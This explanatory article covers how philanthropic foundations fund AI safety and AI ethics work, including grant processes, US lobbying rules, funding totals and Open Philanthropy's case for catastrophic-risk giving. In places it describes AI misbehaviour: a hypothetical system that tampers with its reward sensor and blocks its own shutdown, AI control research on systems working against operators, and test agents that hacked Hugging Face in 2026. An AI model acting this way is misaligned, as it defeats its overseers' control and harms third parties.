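# Philanthropic foundations and AI risk: how they fund research and reach the public

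## Foundations, grants and the kinds of AI work they pay for

A foundation is a nonprofit that gives grants from an endowment (a stock of invested money) or from a donor's continuing gifts. Foundations and donor-funded nonprofits pay for much of the research on artificial intelligence (AI) risk done outside companies and governments, and for much of the effort to bring AI risk to public attention. They disagree about which risks matter and whom to address, and their critics doubt that private donors should have so much say.

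Philanthropists funded AI before the current boom, when their money counted for more. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars, largely to university laboratories, when a laptop was enough to train the model for a celebrated paper. Companies now spend billions, which no foundation can match. Donors have mostly moved to work without a commercial return, such as policy research and auditing models. Only a minority of funders support this work, and many large foundations do more to encourage their grantees to use AI than to examine it.

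### AI safety and AI ethics

The AI work that foundations fund falls roughly into two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI. It deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, job loss and damage to children. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems, above all very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Its funders worry most about catastrophic risk, the risk that misuse, accidents or loss of control could cause harm on a global scale, up to human extinction.

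AI safety and AI ethics overlap. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff note that people in both fields may work on privacy, manipulation, misinformation, labour displacement and independent auditing, and they warn that the two labels misdescribe many individuals. The fields differ partly in method. Safety researchers lean towards technical questions, such as whether a system stays reliable under unusual conditions or whether anyone can interpret its inner workings, while AI ethics draws more on philosophy, sociology and policy studies.

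Some foundations fund work on both AI's social effects and ways to reduce its risks. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations concerned with AI's effects on democracy, work, education and the arts. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes it as a five-year initiative. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant record also lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI.

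The history of AI safety explains much about its donors. Campos and Schiff begin with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name to speed up the arrival of highly capable AI. Around 2005 its staff concluded that such a system might do enormous harm, including causing human extinction, and turned to preventing it, with money from a small group of private donors. Over the following decade this circle drew close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time. A group of Oxford academics coined the movement's name in 2011. People who reason this way compare causes by how much is at stake and how far an extra dollar would help, so a modest probability of extinction can outrank a certain but smaller harm. Several of the largest AI safety funders came out of the movement. Critics call the catastrophic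 risks speculative, and Campos and Schiff also report the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

### Who decides, and who can object

US tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. The Internal Revenue Service's guidance page *EO operational requirements* says that a family or other small group typically controls a private foundation, which gets much of its income from a few sources and from investments, while a public charity gets more of its support from the general public or government. Congress set tighter rules for private foundations because they are less open to public scrutiny. They must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year and pay a 1.39% tax on investment income, according to PolicyRisk's *Private Foundations* (2026). Inside Philanthropy's *IP Explainer* adds that they must disclose every grantee and grant amount in an annual filing.

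The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Ford Foundation are endowed foundations of this type. Their founders died decades ago, and boards of trustees now control the money. The Sloan Foundation lists a former chief executive of General Motors as chair of its board, which also includes senior academics. No living donor can cut off such a foundation over a grant he dislikes. The foundation also does not need to raise money, so outsiders who object have little leverage beyond publicity.

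Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, spends mainly the money of two living donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Its staff recommend grants, and a separate body, such as the couple's Good Ventures Foundation, makes the legal decision and pays. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* reports that over 99.5% of the grants its leaders conditionally approve are paid, and that in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. The effective veto therefore lies with senior staff and ultimately with the donors, since the organisation depends on their continued gifts.

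Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, designs giving strategies for wealthy people. It moves most money through recommendations, on which its clients make the final decisions, and also runs its own funds. It looks for advisory clients who give at least $1 million a year. For donors who give more than $100,000, it offers private funds whose reports go to the donors and not to the public. Longview explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that this lets it support riskier or confidential projects. But it also prevents outsiders from examining those grants, which is a real drawback in a field that critics already call insular.

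Unlike these funders, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is mainly a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and it gives grants as a secondary activity. It therefore sets the message as well as choosing the recipients. In 2025 it made eight grants totalling $7.08 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field last updated on 1 November. FLI's one open programme pays people who make media about AI safety, and FLI tells applicants in advance which themes it prefers.

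Two other funders do not fit neatly into these types. For years the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed money from a single donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, until Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. Part-time evaluators recommend grants through a common procedure, but the donors can refuse them. There were twelve evaluators in 2026, two of them anonymous. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation it had published, after finding public statements by the recipient objectionable. The company that administers the process had also declined to forward some applications that evaluators wanted to fund, and its chief executive acknowledged "confusion and uncertainty" and a backlash from some evaluators. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, makes grants for work on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems, and invests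 in companies in the same areas. It finds most of its grantees through its own research and does not reply to most proposals.

### The path of a grant

A university group can seek money from Coefficient Giving by answering an open call, but more commonly a member of Coefficient's staff (the "grant investigator") approaches the group. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether to investigate the idea further. The investigation usually lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers the planned work, the likely obstacles, and what the group would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then makes the case for the grant in writing to managers and leadership, who generally decide within one or two weeks and sometimes ask for a narrower project or an additional post.

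Programme officers have some room to act on their own judgement. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes rules that date from its years as Open Philanthropy. Up to 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking could go through a much shorter approval process. Up to another 40% could go to grants that had not persuaded senior staff, as long as those staff could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more.

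The Sloan Foundation puts more weight on outside opinion than Coefficient does. Its *Grantmaking Strategy* describes a process that begins with a letter of inquiry. For larger or more complex proposals, the foundation may then consult independent experts, and the applicant may answer their comments in writing. The process is close to academic peer review, and revision is common and sometimes extensive. The foundation approves grants above $250,000 only four times a year. Coefficient's investigation depends more on the judgement of one person and that person's superiors, which is probably quicker but gives outside specialists no regular place in the decision.

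After leaders approve a grant, lawyers and administrators handle it. In 2024, the median wait for payment from Coefficient was 50 days for US universities, 76 for foreign universities and 22 for other US nonprofits. Including the earlier stages, a typical grant to an American university takes three to five months.

Universities keep part of a grant as overhead, to cover buildings, administration and other general costs. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits this overhead to 10% of direct costs. A $110 grant can therefore include $10 of overhead, but a $100 grant cannot, because $10 is about 11% of the remaining $90. Coefficient calls the limit non-negotiable in its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, which gives 15% as the usual limit for other organisations.

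Universities set their own minimum rates for indirect costs. Under its *Indirect Costs* policy, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) asks for at least 15% on foundation awards, excluding capital equipment. On $1 million of direct costs with no capital equipment, that is $50,000 more than Coefficient's cap allows. FAS will accept the grant only if the researcher recovers the difference another way. For instance, the grant could cover part of a professor's salary that the university would otherwise have paid, so the cap moves some costs into the project budget without eliminating them.

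By default, Coefficient Giving does not ask for a formal written report. Its investigator calls or sends a form about every six months, and what it learns from these conversations plays "a central part" in whether it renews the grant. Coefficient begins a new investigation as the grant's end date approaches.

### How much freedom each kind of grant leaves

A project grant pays for a specific piece of work. The funder often sets the subject in advance through a request for proposals, a public call for applications on topics it names. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, joined Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on safety among interacting AI systems, with awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. The researcher chooses the method and the detailed question within the funders' topic.

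General support pays for an organisation as a whole, and its leaders may move the money as plans change. This gives them far more day-to-day freedom than a project grant. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety, $25.6 million of such support over three years. Funders regain influence when a grant is due for renewal, especially if they supply most of the budget. Having several funders reduces the influence of each. The research nonprofit FAR.AI names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), so no single funder need be decisive.

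Fellowships go to individuals, who can in principle change direction as their research develops. BlueDot now offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. Funders can also stop fellowships easily. FLI suspended its doctoral fellowship in 2026 while it reassessed the programme.

An endowed centre has more permanent funding than a project that depends on grants. The financier Stephen Schwarzman gave $350 million in 2018 towards a college of computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A donor shapes such an institution when he founds it, through its purpose and perhaps its first appointments. Afterwards he lacks a grantmaker's usual means of influence, because the staff do not have to ask him to renew their funding every two or three years.

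In a pooled fund, several foundations put money under joint control. Humanity AI's partners agreed to coordinate their separate grants first and to pool money only from 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence*. For example, MacArthur Foundation alone chose the recipients of the grants described in its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled money, according to The NonProfit Times' *10 Funders, $500 Million Targeting AI and Humanity*. The pooled fund is still small compared with the $500 million commitment. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists $8 million in first awards and $10 million for an open call. Europe has had a pooled fund for longer. The European AI & Society Fund, which has 20 funders,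 reports €13.6 million in awards since 2020 in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Pooling makes it harder for any single foundation to dictate terms to a recipient, but a proposal has to fit what the committee's members can agree on.

### What the law lets each of them say about a bill

Whether an organisation may campaign for or against a particular law depends on its legal form. Private foundations effectively cannot, because they owe an excise tax on any money they spend on lobbying. The IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* describes the tax as "so significant that it generally acts as a lobbying prohibition". Lobbying includes contacting legislators to support or oppose legislation, urging the public to contact them, and campaigning on ballot measures. In 2015, the US Tax Court upheld severe penalties on a foundation and its manager over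 radio messages about ballot initiatives, according to Lewis Rice's *Tax Court Addresses Penalties on Lobbying by Private Foundations* (2016).

Under the IRS's *Taxable expenditures* guidance, foundations may still discuss broad social and economic problems, even ones a legislature is working on, as long as they do not address the merits of a specific proposal. A foundation can therefore pay for a film on the dangers of AI, but it cannot commission an advertisement that tells viewers to support a named AI bill.

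Most public charities can file a one-page form to elect the "expenditure test", which lets them spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of charitable expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above $1.5 million. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives a ceiling of $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of expenditure. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). Grassroots lobbying urges the general public to press legislators, while direct lobbying addresses legislators or their staff, according to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2021). A charity that spends $5 million a year may therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying, including up to $100,000 on grassroots appeals. The most any charity may spend on grassroots appeals under the test is $250,000,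 which does not buy much national advertising. Charities that do not elect the test face a vaguer standard, under which the IRS weighs all the circumstances to decide whether lobbying is a "substantial" part of their work.

A third legal form, the social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, may lobby as its sole or primary activity, according to the IRS. Groups that want to lobby heavily therefore often want a sister organisation of this type.

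Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a private foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided it does not earmark the money for lobbying. A grant for a specific project may safely cover up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. For example, if a charity plans a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give $150,000 without owing tax, but if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. The law therefore restricts what a foundation may ask for much more than what its money may indirectly make possible. Coefficient Giving has more latitude, since it works through several legal entities and lists projects that involve lobbying among those it can support. Funders in Switzerland, Britain or Germany are subject to their own countries' charity law.

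### Who gives how much

There is no official register of AI philanthropy. The most useful count is Manifund's bulletin, which covers only AI safety. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, is itself a small funder. The table uses the bulletin's November 2026 figures, adds Humanity AI's pooled money, and gives the source of each number.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose figures |
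|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 2025: compiler's sum of the funder's public grant lists. 2026: funder's own, for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit shareholder of OpenAI) | $0 | $250m | 2026: compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Funder's own; 2026 is a target from a hiring page since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2025: from a page on the Effective Altruism Forum. 2026: funder's own upper limit, for all its causes |
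| Astralis Foundation (pools donors' money, works in Europe and Asia) | no figure | $100m | Funder's own target for money "mobilised", not necessarily granted |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Funder's own; 2026 covers the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons (joint grant rounds for several donors) | $0 | $45m | Funder's own, first round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (fast grants from many donors) | $15m | $40m | 2025: compiler's estimate. 2026: private communication to the compiler |
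| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2025: funder's own. 2026: compiler's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11m | 2026: compiler's projection from the funder's running totals |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (German investor Jan Beckers) | no figure | $10m | Compiler's estimate from a pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Future of Life Institute | $7m | no figure | Funder's own |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Funder's own data; 2026 projected from ten months |
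| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1m | $4m | 2025: funder's grant database. 2026: compiler's estimate |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund only | $0 | over $18m | Funders' own announcement of May 2026 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total, and there are fewer independent sources of money than rows. Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient Giving, $29 million of SFF's main round and part of Lightcone Commons, to which Tallinn also contributes. BlueDot regrants money that came partly from Coefficient. Coefficient alone makes up about 70% of the 2025 column and a little over half of the 2026 column, which is much less certain.

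The figures in the 2026 column are also uncertain because estimates changed during the year. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's giving for the year at about $350 million, by doubling six months of growth in a total on Longview's website, but the November figure is $200 million. SFF's figure rose from a planned $20–40 million to $64 million. Overall funding is almost certainly growing, since several large funders expect to give two or three times what they gave in 2025. The July edition also noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that public alarm about AI had not yet brought in many new large donors.

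Funding for work on present harms is harder to compare with these numbers. Humanity AI's $500 million over five years averages $100 million a year, but most of it will be grants that each foundation makes independently, and no one publishes a combined annual total.

### Where the funders part

Funders differ most over which risks to pay for. In its 2026 call for founders of new AI safety organisations, Coefficient automatically discards any submission unrelated to catastrophic risk. Humanity AI focuses on democracy, education and work, so a proposal on hiring algorithms or school software would fit there. Each side can argue that the other neglects the people who most need protection, whether those alive today or everyone a catastrophe would affect. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about values.

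Funders also differ over audience, with Schmidt Sciences directing its safety money to academic researchers and FLI paying video makers and other creators to reach the general public. Even funders with nearly the same fears disagree about public campaigning. The company that runs SFF's process says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen the public debate, even though Tallinn himself favours speed limits and off-switches for AI.

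Funders range from those that publish lists of the projects they want to those, like the GTR fund, that say they back people and let them choose the project. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis find most of their grantees through their own research, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. Open applications are more common at SFF, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which give smaller grants. A researcher whose idea is not on any funder's list will probably have to start with one of these four.

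## Open Philanthropy and the case for funding work on catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has funded AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released. It also gives large sums to global health and farm animal welfare, so it has always argued for AI work partly by comparing it with other causes. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of the organisation, made that case at length in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He announced that AI would be its biggest bet of the year, mainly in senior staff time, which was then scarcer than money. His essay already contains most of the arguments Coefficient's staff now make for the work, and some of the better objections to it.

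### The argument of 2016

Open Philanthropy compared causes by their importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how much useful work there is to do).

Karnofsky's argument for importance starts from "transformative AI", his term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A companion essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), defines the term more precisely. AI would count as transformative if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology of that magnitude, or if it could perform, for roughly what human workers cost, the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016. Very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might also qualify. Karnofsky wanted the term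 to include systems that have a few extraordinary abilities but don't match people at everything.

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036, at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He admitted that the evidence was thin. The most useful survey of AI researchers implied a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs within about the same period, but he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. He learned little from estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power. He gave more weight to long conversations with a few researchers about which technical problems stood between existing systems and transformative ones.

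Karnofsky saw two ways such AI could cause a global catastrophe. One was misuse by an authoritarian government or a terrorist group that gained a very powerful technology through AI. The other was an accident, in which an AI system pursued a badly specified goal. He illustrated accidents with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. In an Atari game the reward is the score, so a system that maximises it plays well. A more capable system with access to the outside world might find it easier to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then stop anyone from switching the system off. This would solve the problem the engineers set, but not in a way they wanted. Testing might not reveal the flaw, because the system would behave this way only once it had enough ability and access to succeed.

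Karnofsky expected people to take precautions, so he did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he thought it likely enough to matter given the stakes. He also listed unemployment and inequality as risks, but ranked them lower because they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. A funder who starts from present harms would reject this ranking.

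The case for neglectedness was simpler. In 2016, companies and universities were spending heavily on AI, but only a few organisations worked on its catastrophic risks. Most of these were connected to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. AI researchers had little professional incentive to study these risks. The only other private donor on a similar scale was Elon Musk, who had shifted his focus to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

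Karnofsky's main reservation had long been tractability. He thought transformative AI might be more than a century away and could use methods so different that early safety research would be useless. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, if transformative AI came within 20 years, it was more likely to resemble existing systems, so his objection was weakest in the scenario that worried him most. Second, he had learned of concrete problems that researchers could already work on, such as preventing systems from tampering with their rewards, keeping them reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and making their workings easier for people to understand.

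Karnofsky did not claim that this research would succeed. Open Philanthropy practised what it called "hits-based giving", which accepts that many grants will fail as long as a few might succeed on a very large scale. It also wanted more people with technical training to think about the risks, which could be valuable even if their first projects failed. Karnofsky thought philanthropy works best when it supports the slow growth of a field, which means backing groups more for their leadership and mission than for their immediate plans. He expected to pay for fellowships, workshops and university centres as well as particular research projects.

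The organisation's favourite evidence for this approach is a training programme now called MATS. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some people at Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and some people that able and motivated would surely have entered the field anyway. The figures count people in jobs, but Karnofsky's argument depends on how far those people have reduced risk, which is harder to establish.

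### How a long shot can outrank a sure thing

The comparison between causes is easier to follow with numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a donor has $10 million. Spending it on malaria nets would almost certainly save 2,000 lives. For AI safety, suppose there is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years and, if it does, a 5% chance that it causes a catastrophe that kills one billion people. The probability of the catastrophe is then 0.5%, and the expected number of deaths is 5 million. If spending the $10 million on AI safety removed one thousandth of that risk, it would save 5,000 lives in expectation, two and a half times as many as the nets.

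| What changes | Chance of transformative AI | Share of the risk that $10m removes | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Work is less tractable | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 500 |
| Transformative AI is less likely | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| Field already spends $1bn a year | 10% | about 1 in 70,000 | 72 |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | – | – | 2,000 |

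If the AI work is a tenth as tractable, the nets do four times as much good. The two do equal good if $10 million removes one part in 2,500 of the risk. Nobody can measure that share to within a factor of ten, so a calculation like this cannot show which cause is better. The nets also do more good if the chance of transformative AI is 1%, the only figure in which Karnofsky was highly confident.

The row for a field that already spends $1 billion a year adds the assumption that each doubling of the field's spending removes a thousandth of the risk. Another $10 million a year would double the spending of a field that spends $10 million, but add only 1% to that of a field that spends $1 billion. This row should trouble Coefficient Giving more than the others, because its own grants have made AI safety much less neglected than it was in 2016. Its leaders can answer that the case for funding has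 grown stronger on the other two criteria. They think transformative AI may be only a few years away, and Coefficient Giving reports that better AI systems have made experimental safety research more tractable.

Even on the starting assumptions, the chance that the donor's money prevents the catastrophe is only 1 in 200,000. Some donors would refuse that bet, perhaps reasonably. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, accepts it. He described AI to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and argued that philanthropy should take up causes with a strong ethical case that neither voters nor markets will pay for.

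Coefficient's staff calculate the value of long shots in other areas. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, quotes a post by Coefficient's Dylan Matthews on the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports to a small fleet of American ships. Coefficient's global health and wellbeing teams want each dollar they spend to produce 1,000 units of benefit. By that standard, Matthews wrote, $1.7 million would be a fair price for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early. That implies early repeal is worth about 170 billion units. Economists can dispute that figure with data on ships and cargoes, but it is hard to see what data would establish the equivalent figure for a year of AI safety research.

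Some critics of this case accept long shots in general. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay critical of much AI safety work, endorses expected-value reasoning about pandemics but rejects extending it to human extinction through AI. It credits effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness. A 2019 report convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries, but governments mostly failed to act. The essay treats AI as an amplifier of dangers that already exist. On this view, a donor worried about AI-assisted bioweapons should spend the money on biosecurity.

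We can use past pandemics to estimate how often they occur and how much harm they do, but there are no past AI catastrophes to use in the same way. That is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of AI risk, though not to assume the probability is zero. Coefficient also gave more than $150 million to biosecurity in roughly the first eight months of 2026, money that would be useful even if its fears about AI proved mistaken.

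### From caution to publicity

In 2016, Karnofsky worried that publicity would make the problem worse. He thought efforts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to crude and inaccurate media coverage. More such coverage could lead governments to regulate too early, which he believed would probably do harm by slowing a useful technology or driving research underground or abroad. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk, and Open Philanthropy's plan relied on recruiting those researchers.

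Karnofsky also saw that grants could create bad incentives, because people whose job is to think about the misuse of AI benefit when the subject gets as much attention as possible. He was still willing to fund careful public analysis of when regulation would be advisable, even if the analysts concluded that regulation would not be advisable for the foreseeable future. His caution applied mainly to raising alarm, since he was publishing long essays on the subject himself.

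Coefficient has since become much more willing to address the public. Its communications team doubled in size between the end of 2024 and March 2026. The clearest recent example of its funding for public information is a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI progress. The donors have also begun to make the case themselves. Cari Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that AI resembles nuclear power, where early accidents brought such heavy regulation that the American industry stalled for decades. She argued that more thoughtful regulation earlier might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Karnofsky shares her fear of bad regulation, but he had concluded from it that governments should wait.

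The most striking change came in May 2026, when Coefficient published a letter that George Rosenfeld, its deputy director for global catastrophic risks, had written to his family and friends in April. Coefficient said it did so because "more people should be having these kinds of conversations". *A personal letter on transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026) warns of engineered pandemics, of a few people using AI to seize lasting power, and of AI systems that escape human control. Rosenfeld acknowledges that his expectations are "not mainstream" and that he had long been sceptical. He thinks a sensible world would be coordinating to slow AI development right down. He encourages readers who find the arguments persuasive to speak to people they know, contact a political representative or work on the problem themselves.

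Open Philanthropy would probably not have published Rosenfeld's letter in 2016, when Karnofsky hoped to raise interest in the risks without making people see AI as more threatening than beneficial. Still, the letter is far from the crude coverage that Karnofsky complained about. Rosenfeld thinks humanity is more likely than not to avoid the worst outcomes, and he spends a section on the diseases and poverty that AI might end. He recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book on AI takeover, but calls its conclusion overconfident. Coefficient also presents the letter as one employee's personal view, so it does not commit the organisation to campaigning for a slowdown.

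The reasons for caution had weakened by then. Silence made sense when AI systems could do little and few politicians had noticed them, but by 2026 the public was going to hear about AI risk whatever Coefficient did. The hostility that Karnofsky predicted arrived, though much of it came from politicians and investors. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has attacked organisations linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. According to AFP, the attention followed a series of warnings about AI. Berger concedes that "being weird is a cost", and an organisation that speaks more openly about its fears can expect more attacks like these.

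### The expansion of 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 probably covers a wider set of AI grants. Some of the committed money will reach grantees over several years.

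In March 2026, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff could do more good in the long run by helping create organisations that could put money to use later. But six months later, the organisation was on course to nearly triple its giving.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for funding this work quickly. Its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, partly because AI systems that write software are improving rapidly and AI companies' revenue is growing. They also expect a wave of new donors, many of them probably employees of those companies. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

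The most visible change has been in the size of grants. In 2025, the technical safety team gave $157 million in more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000. In 2026, Coefficient approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution. Geoffrey Irving will lead research there on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks also date from 2026.

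Coefficient encouraged Redwood Research and Epoch AI, both established grantees, to expand. Redwood studies AI control, or methods for using an AI system safely even if it may be working against its operators. Redwood received a $36 million grant in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff then recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. Epoch's funding is a three-year renewal worth more than twice what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years. This raises Epoch's annual support from less than $8.5 million to nearly $23 million, and it plans to roughly triple its capacity.

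Coefficient also approves grants much faster now. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman will use the money to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

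The organisation also does more to create new groups. It particularly hopes that its 2026 call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, will attract people who now work at leading AI companies. A separate team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across longer periods.

Coefficient still funds its older causes alongside AI. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced in November 2026 a further $3.5 billion for global health programmes chosen by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, including $2 billion for malaria. His reasons, that more donors are coming and that grantees need time to grow, are nearly the same as those for expanding AI funding. He adds that Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have long wanted to give their money away faster. Part of the AI expansion therefore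 reflects a general decision to spend more rather than a new judgement about the danger of AI.

### Friends, advisers and outsiders

Karnofsky raised the possibility that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", in which close advisers and other effective altruists reinforced one another's views. He had reason to worry, because the advisers he relied on most for his forecast, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were by his account close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He also pointed out that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample of AI researchers. But these friendships let him hear unusually detailed discussions among people doing advanced research, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at least well placed to judge where the technology was going.

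To test its views, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside its circle and made a particular effort to reach sceptics. Karnofsky reported that 25 had agreed so far, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They included fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most seemed to support his general aims. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject, however, which makes their support weaker evidence. The conversations also likely overstate agreement, because a few prominent people who were probably very sceptical declined to talk.

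More broadly, critics say that AI safety funders are insular because they hire and promote from within the effective altruism movement, so few of their staff have worked in mainstream philanthropy or practical politics. Grantmakers who used to be researchers may prefer research to political advocacy simply because they understand it better. Rejected applicants also complain that they cannot tell what standard they failed to meet.

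All foundations have habits and favourites, but in some fields they can use results to correct them. If a malaria programme fails, someone can count the people who still fall ill. GiveWell can estimate that a $10 million grant for contraceptives will provide about 920,000 years of protection for couples, and anyone who doubts the number can check the method. An AI safety grantmaker who misjudges a research programme may never find out, so shared assumptions are more dangerous in this field than in most others that Coefficient funds.

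One remedy would be to publish criteria and score each application against them, as many public grant programmes do. Applicants would know what to aim for, and grantmakers would have to notice when their preferences departed from their stated aims. The usual objection is that applicants would chase the score, for example by arranging dozens of pointless meetings with congressional staff. This risk is real, but it is mostly a reason to avoid bad criteria and not to follow scores mechanically. Grantmakers could record the scores and still overrule them with a written reason.

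Berger told Smith that many of Coefficient's staff, such as vaccine developers, come from outside effective altruism. Vaccine developers work on a different programme, so they are limited evidence about the backgrounds of the AI staff. The recent hiring of Caleb Watney to lead AI policy work in Washington is more relevant.

A better defence is that the insiders have a good forecasting record. Berger worked mostly on global health at the organisation and doubted that the AI work was as important as his colleagues believed. In his 2025 letter he admits that people who expected rapid AI progress have made much more accurate predictions than he did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research. Berger argues that a group like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.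 He is probably right, and the episode is good evidence that paying for expertise before anyone needs it can work. It is weaker evidence that Coefficient chooses the right grants. People can be right about the speed of AI progress and still choose the wrong projects, and a closed circle would find it much harder to notice a poor choice of project than a wrong forecast.

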